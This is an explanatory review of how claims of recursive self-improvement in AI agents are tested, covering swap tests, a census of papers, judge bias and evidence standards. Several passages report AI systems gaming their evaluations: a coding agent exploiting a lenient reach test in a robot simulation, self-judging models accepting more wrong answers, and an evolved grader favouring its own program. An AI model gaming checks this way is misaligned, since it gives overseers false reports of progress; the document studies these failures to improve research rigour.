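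To show that a self-improvement loop's gains are repeatable, researchers have to rerun the whole loop from the same start and audit each result. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran their system AIDE² three times, and the runs accepted seven, four and two rewrites. They tested only the agents from the first run on outside benchmarks, so the evidence that the gains repeat comes from the loop's own scores.

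A better improver is one that produces better systems than an earlier improver does from the same starting point and with the same budget. For example, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, while the original improver added 4.9 points to the same system.

A compounding claim is that the improver's advantage grows with each update, for example from 2 points after the first to 4 after the second and 7 after the third. Supporting it requires comparing improvers after each update.

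A paper needs evidence for each of its claims, because none of them implies the others. For example, an improver can get better while the system's score stays the same.

### Why one run cannot show a better improver

If a loop gains 0.1 in an early round and 0.8 in a later one, the cause may be a better improver or a change in the system it works on. In an example by Chen and colleagues, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 starting from A and 0.8 starting from B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, their gains differ by 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good. Matching the systems by score would not reveal the problem, since A and B have the same score.

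The table compares this explanation with the opposite one, in which only the improver matters. The run produces only the first and last columns of numbers.

| Explanation | Early improver on A | Later improver on A | Early improver on B | Later improver on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the improver matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Those two columns are the same under both explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs cannot distinguish the explanations either if each state of the system always comes with the same improver. The opposite mistake is also possible. A system close to a perfect score has little left to gain, so its gains shrink even if the improver gets better.

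A swap test supplies a missing comparison between the early and later improvers. Researchers make two copies of system A, let each improver work on one copy with the same budget, and audit the results. If both copies gain 0.1, the later improver is no better from that starting point. If the later improver's copy gains 0.8 while the other gains 0.1, the later improver is better from that starting point, though perhaps not from others.

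### Which tests the papers report

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant. By 17 October 2026 there were 173, of which 106 had appeared since 1 September. They excluded surveys, theory, position papers and others that did not run and evaluate an improvement loop, which left 114. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 use the idea only as motivation. These are the counts for the 90:

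| Reported in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test that goes beyond the development tasks | 81 | 90% |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 | 60% |
| Uncertainty for the headline result | 46 | 51% |
| Audits at several rounds | 39 | 43% |
| A comparison method with a matched budget | 33 | 37% |
| Audits of at least two full runs of the loop | 20 | 22% |
| A control with the feedback removed or randomised | 17 | 19% |
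| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 | 19% |
| The loop's own score and an audit score for the same rounds | 10 | 11% |

The first two rows differ by 27 papers. In 14, the researchers also used the test tasks for selection, for example to choose which saved version to report, so the winner's curse affects the final score. Five kept only part of the test separate, and eight did not report how the test tasks related to the loop.

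Repeated runs were much rarer than good product tests. Sixty-six papers reported a single run of the loop or did not give the number of runs. Cost is an obvious reason, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Only six papers combined audits at several rounds, audited reruns and a comparison with a matched budget.

Some of the low percentages are less worrying than they look, because 36 of the 90 papers claim only a better product and do not need evidence about the process. It is fairer to count only the papers that make a given claim. Of the 45 that claim accumulating gains, 27 report audits at several rounds, four report only audited reruns, and 14 report neither.

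Of the 114 papers, 26 claim a better improver, and only four of those report a swap test with a matched budget. Three more report a swap test without stating that the budgets matched. Seven compare a run in which the improver changes with a run in which it stays fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nine make some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three make no comparison.

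The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 papers that made a comparison. These results are about as one-sided as the original psychology results that the Open Science Collaboration tried to replicate, so publication bias may have affected them too.

Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in 20 better-known systems that an earlier survey had picked as representative, including STaR and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nine of the 20 were tested on tasks not used for selection, and five had audited reruns. Eight were said to produce a better improver, but only one of these, STOP, had a swap test.

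### How reliable the counts are

An AI assistant read the papers and proposed all the initial codes. To check its work, a human coder independently coded 30 randomly chosen papers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader, who did not know who had assigned which code, sided with the human on 174 of them. The assistant was wrong on about 19% of the sampled entries, not counting any mistakes that the human also made. Chen and colleagues corrected the codes for the sampled papers and clarified the coding rules, but for the other papers they mostly relied on codes that the assistant had revised and nobody had checked individually.

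The errors tend to make the papers look better than they are. The sample includes 22 of the 90 papers. Of these, 45% report a test on tasks that were not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% report audited reruns, compared with 22%. With only 22 papers, the 95% interval around the 45% runs from 27% to 65%, so the 60% figure could still be right.

That tests on unused tasks were more common than audited reruns is better established than either percentage. In the whole sample, ten papers had a test on unused tasks but no audited reruns, and two had the reverse (p = .04 by McNemar's test). The estimate of how many papers make claims that go beyond their tests is much weaker, because it was 30% in the full count and 55% in the sample, and the human and the assistant agreed on this item only slightly more often than chance.

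The count of swap tests is more reliable because another coder independently reviewed every paper that claims a better improver. It still depends on a strict definition, which excludes three tests without a stated budget. Including them would raise the count from four of 26 to seven.

These numbers describe only what researchers reported. A team that repeated its loop five times but left this out of the paper is counted as having no reruns. The counts also don't measure how many of the loops work, since a system can be a real improvement even if its developers tested it badly.

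### Three swap tests with different results

Tan and colleagues built a system that can change a model's training data, harness or weights. A scheduler chooses what to change next, and after each round another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all of these roles. For the swap test, the researchers took the system released after the first round and improved it once with the original improver and once with the rewritten one. The rewritten improver led to higher scores on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

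The average gains of 7.2 and 4.9 points come from five seeds, but Tan and colleagues do not report how much the gains varied between seeds. With five independent runs of each improver, a 2.3-point advantage is at least two standard errors only if the standard deviation between runs is no more than about 1.8 points. For simpler agents, Darzi and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.7 points on single benchmarks. Averaging over four benchmarks might halve that, putting the advantage between 1.5 and 3 standard errors. The advantage is therefore suggestive evidence of a better improver, and good evidence only if the runs were fairly stable.

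Tan and colleagues also ran the loop for five rounds with and without updates to the improver. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. The gap widened every round, but it grew by 2.3 points in the second round and only 0.7 in the fifth, so the widening alone doesn't show that the gains compounded. The later rounds also don't show whether the improver kept getting better, because by then the two loops were working on different systems, and the system in the loop with updates had less room to improve.

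In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of a solution and keeps the best. They had the program improve its own code, then gave each version the same weak solution to a problem, predicting the output of a hidden rule from unreliable examples, and scored the results on 50 new instances. Over five runs with GPT-4, the program did better on average after one to three rounds of self-improvement than at the start. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it got worse.

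One improver made with GPT-4 also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. The gains ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 53.9 on a logic problem. Zelikman and colleagues had picked this improver because it did well on the first problem, but that selection could not inflate its scores on the new ones. They point out that a program better at improving other solutions is not necessarily better at improving itself, so the result does not show that the gains would compound.

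AIDE² is a research agent that writes and tests code for tasks such as training machine learning models. An outer agent rewrites it and keeps a new version if its average grade on hidden data is the highest so far. There is good evidence that this produced a better product. In eight days, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and on four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that the same company had developed over two years.

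Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an evolved agent would make a better outer agent. All six runs started from the version accepted at step 47. In three runs, that version did the rewriting, and in the other three the company's own agent did it, as in the original run. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the company's agent.

The evolved agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the company's agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs of each agent are too few to show a difference. The six runs would have taken about 24 days one after another at the speed of the original run, and the researchers call the cost of a decisive test prohibitive. They do not claim a better improver, so AIDE² is not one of the 26 papers.

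A swap test is also only as reliable as the scores it uses. One of the other two papers with a matched swap test describes MASS, a system in which a single model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from model judges rose, but scores on two benchmarks where programs check the answers fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

### Loops that improved the wrong score

In 64 of the 90 papers, the researchers did not report results showing whether gains in the loop's own score carried over to an audit. In 22 of the other 26, at least some of the gains did not fully carry over. The 22 out of 26 is not a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and some of the cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant. Chen and colleagues also found a clear case of the winner's curse. When the developers of a system called Athanor re-tested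 23 of their best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores (p = .003).

A loop's own tests can also keep showing progress even if the loop never solves its main task. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had coding agents improve a simulated household robot for 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. A change was accepted only if it fixed a recorded failure and then did well against the old version on new scenes and on a separate task. Many changes passed, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

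Part of the problem was a bad test. The robot passed the test for reaching an object if it got inside a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. But even real improvements to single steps may not help with the whole task, because the robot never succeeds if one step always fails. Almost all the accepted changes were to perception, the first step. In the last twenty rounds, the robot still could not find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. People also had to repair the tests and the surrounding software about twice for every accepted change to a skill, so the process was not very autonomous.

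*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes Qwen3 models that answered school mathematics questions with their reasoning suppressed and learned from their own verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. The share of answers they accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Larger tests and more seeds would not have exposed the faulty judging, because the models really did accept more answers.

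Other judges often accepted wrong answers too. Even a strict panel of models from three families accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the training had produced. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so this kind of failure can do the most damage on tasks that a model usually gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues express the resulting error in an audit as

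audited gain − true gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

where λ measures how far the audit's grader shares that bias. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way, and 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated. In Zhou's experiment the bias rose by 22 points, so a grader with a λ of one half would report a gain of 11 points when there was none, even on new questions.

A program can usually check answers in mathematics and programming, while a person or another model usually grades open-ended tasks. In 25 of the 90 papers, at least part of the main result came from open-ended tasks. One of these papers used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, and 15 used a mixture of graders. The other five had no audit.

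## What the cases share, and which standards of evidence have been proposed

The table takes one result from each of the seven cases and sets it beside the outcome of the check.

| Case | Gain reported | What remained after checking | Control that made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mathematics models (Open-RS) | 10 to 15 points on three benchmarks | Almost nothing | Ten evaluation runs of every model in one set-up |
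| Faulty baselines (mixed-policy training) | Better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning | In mathematics, worse results by 3.8 points or more | Baselines trained without the software bugs |
| Random rewards (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 29.1 points on MATH500 from correct rewards | 7.7 points more than from random rewards | Training with random rewards |
| Self-training (majority-vote fine-tuning) | 3.3 points on AIME | 0.8 points on average, possibly nothing | Three training seeds |
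| Selection loops (GEPA, strong start) | 25 points on 16 selection questions | 1.6 and 4.1 points on two tasks | 600 held-out questions |
| Self-rewriting agents (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 30 points on SWE-bench, partly credited to a better improver | A large gain, but a fixed improver also gained 19 points | A run with a fixed improver |
| Papers on recursive self-improvement | A better improver, in 26 papers | A swap test with a matched budget, in four | The swap test |

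Open-RS's gain vanished, and so did the mixed-policy methods' lead in mathematics. GEPA's gain shrank, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot when its developers tested all 225 tasks. In other cases the gain was real but did not support the claim. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, but random rewards produced most of the same rise. The first model trained by majority vote was better than its starting point, but a second run of the same training made the model worse.

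More evaluation runs were enough to reveal the problem with Open-RS's result. They would not have helped in most of the other cases, where the scores were accurate but researchers compared them with the wrong baselines.

The cases cannot show how often reported gains fail, because researchers are more likely to re-run a result that looks doubtful. Some large gains passed the same checks, including Nemotron-RR's 19.6 points on AIME'24.

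### Three proposed standards

Hochlehnert and colleagues wrote their recommendations for comparisons of finished models, Xu and colleagues for studies that follow individual problems through self-training, and Chen and colleagues for whole improvement loops.

| Item | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluation | At least ten runs on small tests (later 30) | A success rate from many answers per problem | Number of seeds stated, no minimum |
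| Repeated training | No rule | At least three training seeds | At least two full runs, for claims that a loop's gains repeat |
| Unchanged or random control | No rule | An untrained model, for every statistic | Random feedback or useless proposals, if the loop scores many candidates |
| Test settings | Tuned for each model, with the right template and a high token limit | Answer lengths recorded after every round | Equal evaluation budgets |
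| Marking | A parser that recognises equivalent answers | No rule | The grader's relation to the loop's own judge |
| Test questions | No rule | Number calculated in advance | Never used for any selection |
| Better improver | No rule | No rule | A swap test |
| Disclosure | Code, prompts and model outputs | An interval for every control | Candidates, seeds, cost and human repairs |

Xu and colleagues also ask that the control have the same design as the experiment. A model tested after each of three rounds has more chances to gain or lose a problem than a control tested only twice. On their 1,163 problems, two tests of the untrained model produced 4 gains and 5 losses, while four tests typically produced 10 gains and 8 losses.

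Under Chen and colleagues' standard, researchers must explain how they chose the version they report, even if they claim only a better product. In 11 of the 90 papers in which researchers call their own system recursively self-improving, the headline result comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation benchmark itself. One experiment in the census shows why separate tasks matter. The developers of RRSI, a system that evolves harnesses, tried a variant without their safeguards against overfitting. It had the highest development score of any variant, 92.8, but scored only 40.3 on unfamiliar kinds of task, within a point of the original harness.

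The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves both a program that writes proofs and a grader that joins the panel scoring them. With that grader on the panel, the evolved program scored higher than a human-made one. Without it, the evolved program scored 4.03 and the human-made one scored 4.08. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results with and without the system's own grader.

### What each standard would have caught

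| Problem | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published score that falls when re-tested | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A starting model tested with a bad prompt | Yes | Partly | No |
| A baseline trained with faulty software | No | No | No |
| A gain that random rewards also produce | No | No | Only with the optional control |
| A result that depends on the training seed | No | Yes | Probably |
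| A score inflated by selection | No | No | Yes |
| No evidence that the improver got better | No | No | Yes |

An untrained control would not expose a bad prompt, because it is tested with the same prompt as the trained model and gets the same low score in every repetition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would have scored about 36 on MATH500 each time, and a rise to 65 from learning the answer format would have looked like a solid gain. Recording answer lengths would catch only the part of the problem that comes from cut-off answers.

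None of the standards would have exposed the DeepSpeed bug directly. Publishing code helps other people find such a bug only if someone examines the code. It would take little work to also require papers to compare every baseline with the best score anyone else has reported for the same model or method, and to explain any large difference. Chandak and colleagues found the low starting scores this way. For trained baselines, researchers can also check their results with a second software package, as Limozin and colleagues did for their corrected SFT results.

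Chen and colleagues' minimum of two runs is less safe than Xu and colleagues' three. A team that ran majority-vote fine-tuning with only the first and third of Xu and colleagues' seeds would have seen two gains and no loss, and might have concluded that the method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can show a repeated result without establishing a reliable gain. They ask authors to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the chance of any gain, and how precise the estimate is.

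Tuning a model's settings on the test questions can also create a false gain. Suppose a model does equally well at all 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and each temperature's score, averaged over ten runs, has an error of about 2 points. The best of the 11 scores will be about 3 points too high. This error mostly cancels if researchers tune the baseline just as thoroughly, but it becomes a false gain of about 3 points if they tune only their own model. Choosing the temperature on other questions avoids the problem.

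### What the standards cost

Repeating an evaluation takes little compute. Ten runs on AIME'24 require 300 answers and 30 runs require 900, and Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their tests on a single rented GPU. Searching for the best temperature takes more compute than the final evaluation, since ten runs at each of 11 temperatures require 3,300 answers.

*Phantom Gains* spent about an eighth of its budget on checks, mostly on extra training seeds. Five of its seven recommended practices need no new experiments if a team has kept its records. However, its estimate of how often the starting model appears to solve new problems without further training stayed within 2 percentage points of the final value only with nine or more evaluations of that model. A study that compares three training methods with three seeds each already has nine if it tests the starting model before every run,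 but a study of one method with three seeds would need extra evaluations.

The cost of meeting Chen and colleagues' standard depends on the claim. A product claim needs one test on unused tasks. Showing that a loop's gains repeat requires running the whole loop again, which would add $22,000 per run for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. Researchers who can't afford that can limit their claim to the single run they made. Frontis-MA1's developers similarly limited their claim by calling their system a step towards recursive self-improvement that does not yet achieve it.

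The standard also separates three budgets that papers often mix up. To be fair, a comparison of products needs an equal budget for answering questions, and a comparison of loops needs an equal budget for search. Whether a loop is worth running depends on the total resources used, including those spent on failed candidates and human work. Giving two loops the same number of proposals does not equalise their budgets, because one proposal may use far more computation than another.

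### How strict the standards should be

Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that unreliable results distort research priorities and lead people to adopt the wrong methods. The mixed-policy papers are an example, because one faulty comparison became the starting point for several more. Researchers who believed the results had less reason to work on the standard two-stage method, which performed better on mathematics.

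False gains matter more when the claim is about self-improvement, because people use such claims to predict how fast AI will advance and to decide which precautions to take. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the automation of AI research in its chapter on loss of control. A false report that AI systems are improving themselves could lead a company to focus on the wrong risk, or lead people to ignore a later, true report.

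The first argument for accepting weaker evidence is the cost of repeated training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jordan and colleagues that suggests reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning methods is computationally infeasible. If every claim required many training runs, only a few companies could afford the largest experiments, and universities might be unable to test expensive ideas at all.

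Strict tests also miss real improvements. If a model goes from never solving a problem to solving it 2.4% of the time, Xu and colleagues' test for newly solved problems has an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the new rate is 1%, the chance is at most about 37%, even with 128 answers. In Hu and Tang's loops, McNemar's test blocked most of the gain that a 7B model made on TREC under greedy acceptance.

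A strict rule gives up more improvement when more of the proposed changes help. Suppose a team tries 20 changes whose effects are additive, each of which truly adds or subtracts 1 point, and measures each with a standard error of 1 point. If ten of the changes help, keeping every change with a positive measured gain improves the system by 6.8 points on average, while keeping only those with significant gains improves it by 1.7. If only two help, the looser rule makes the system 1.2 points worse on average, while the strict rule still improves it by 0.3. A team that knows most of its ideas are good can therefore use a less strict rule than a team testing suggestions from an unreliable source.

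This example concerns the decision about which changes to use, not what to claim about them. A team can keep a promising change after one run and describe it as exploratory, but it is a problem if the abstract presents the change as an established method. Exploratory work therefore doesn't need a lower standard of evidence for its conclusions; it only needs to be publishable with weaker ones. Chen and colleagues support this view by treating the inconclusive AIDE² experiment as a properly tested claim with an uncertain result.

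A high standard of evidence is harder to defend for safety decisions, because missing a real improvement can do more harm than acting on a false one. Suppose that failing to prepare for a real speed-up would do nine times as much harm as preparing needlessly. Preparation is then worthwhile once the probability of a speed-up exceeds 10%. A 3-point gain with a standard error of 2 points has a likelihood ratio of 3.1 to 1, which would raise a 5% probability to 14%. That would justify preparing, but it is far too low to support a claim that the system improves itself. Failure to reach statistical significance also doesn't show that the system does not improve itself.

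### Preregistration, registered reports and checklists

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, published in 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Registration probably made it harder to switch to whichever outcome looked best. But other things also changed between the two periods, such as newer treatments having to improve on better existing care.

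Registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, show a similar difference. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may reflect topic choice, since many of the registered reports were replications. Still, it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers are right, given how often psychology findings fail to replicate.

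Preregistration seems to do less when no journal has committed in advance to publishing the results. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Researchers whose plan is vague, or who abandon it without saying so, keep much of their freedom to choose analyses after seeing the data.

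None of these comparisons directly measures whether the conclusions are true. A lower rate of positive results is a good sign in a literature that has too many, but only replication can show that the remaining positive results are more reliable.

Preregistration has been useful in the few self-improvement studies that tried it. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs did not confirm the losses on Banking77 that their earlier runs had suggested. Chen and colleagues report that MedForge-RSI's developers registered their configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to repeat with other seeds. Preregistration is harder to enforce here than in medicine, because a clinical trial takes years, while a team can privately run a small language-model experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterward. Preregistration also does not prevent or reveal bugs in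 the baseline's software.

Conferences use checklists to ask authors whether they reported details such as error bars, the number of runs and the computing resources they used. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019 along with a policy that encouraged authors to submit code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half to about three quarters in a year. This is a large increase in openness, but the code policy may have contributed more to it than the checklist, and it does not show that the papers' claims became more reliable. Authors can also answer on a checklist that they ran one seed because more would have been too expensive.

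Gundersen and Kjensmo, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, checked 400 papers from two AI conferences for the information needed to reproduce them, and none provided all of it. In machine translation, risky comparisons became more common over a decade even though the risks were well known, so publishing advice is not enough to prevent them.

Research on recursive self-improvement shows weak signs of more rigorous testing. In Chen and colleagues' census, 66% of the papers posted since 1 September 2026 tested the product on tasks not used for selection, compared with 46% of earlier papers. The share with audited reruns rose from 15% to 25%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the first runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 40. Even if practice did improve, the comparison cannot show whether standards, reviewers or something else was responsible.

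### Large gains and laboratory claims

Some gains are too large to need a significance test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as the technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. On a test of only 40 problems, that difference would be about 22 standard errors. The revision changed the questions somewhat, but it could hardly explain most of the 93-point rise.

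This is overwhelming evidence for the product claim that the newer model is much better at such problems, but very little evidence about why. Between the two scores, the companies had more than a year to add computing power, collect better training data and improve their methods. AI systems may have contributed to all of this work, but the two scores can't show whether they did.

Companies can observe the process more closely, but their statements are hard to reconcile. Google's October 2026 safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the same month, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer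 or contribute. It also reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This definition is much weaker than one that requires the improver itself to keep getting better. AI can be important to this work even if research is not speeding up.

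Automating a large part of the work can also speed up the whole only slightly. Suppose writing code takes 20% of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 84% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.25 times, because the other 80% of the work would take just as long. Training runs, experiments and decisions about what to try next can remain bottlenecks.

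A steady rate of progress also does not prove that AI contributed nothing. If further progress is becoming harder, the rate would have fallen without help. Suppose it would have fallen by 15%, but AI tools made researchers 18% more productive. The index would keep rising at about the old rate and would not show AI's contribution. Growth in computing power could also hide a change in either direction.

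The two statements are therefore compatible, but neither shows how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could learn more by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with an older or a newer AI assistant, giving both groups the same computing budget and starting models, and comparing the models they produce. This would be a swap test that includes human researchers. The drawback is that some teams would have to work for months without the company's best tools. The test would also need enough projects to distinguish the effect of a better assistant from that of a better team.
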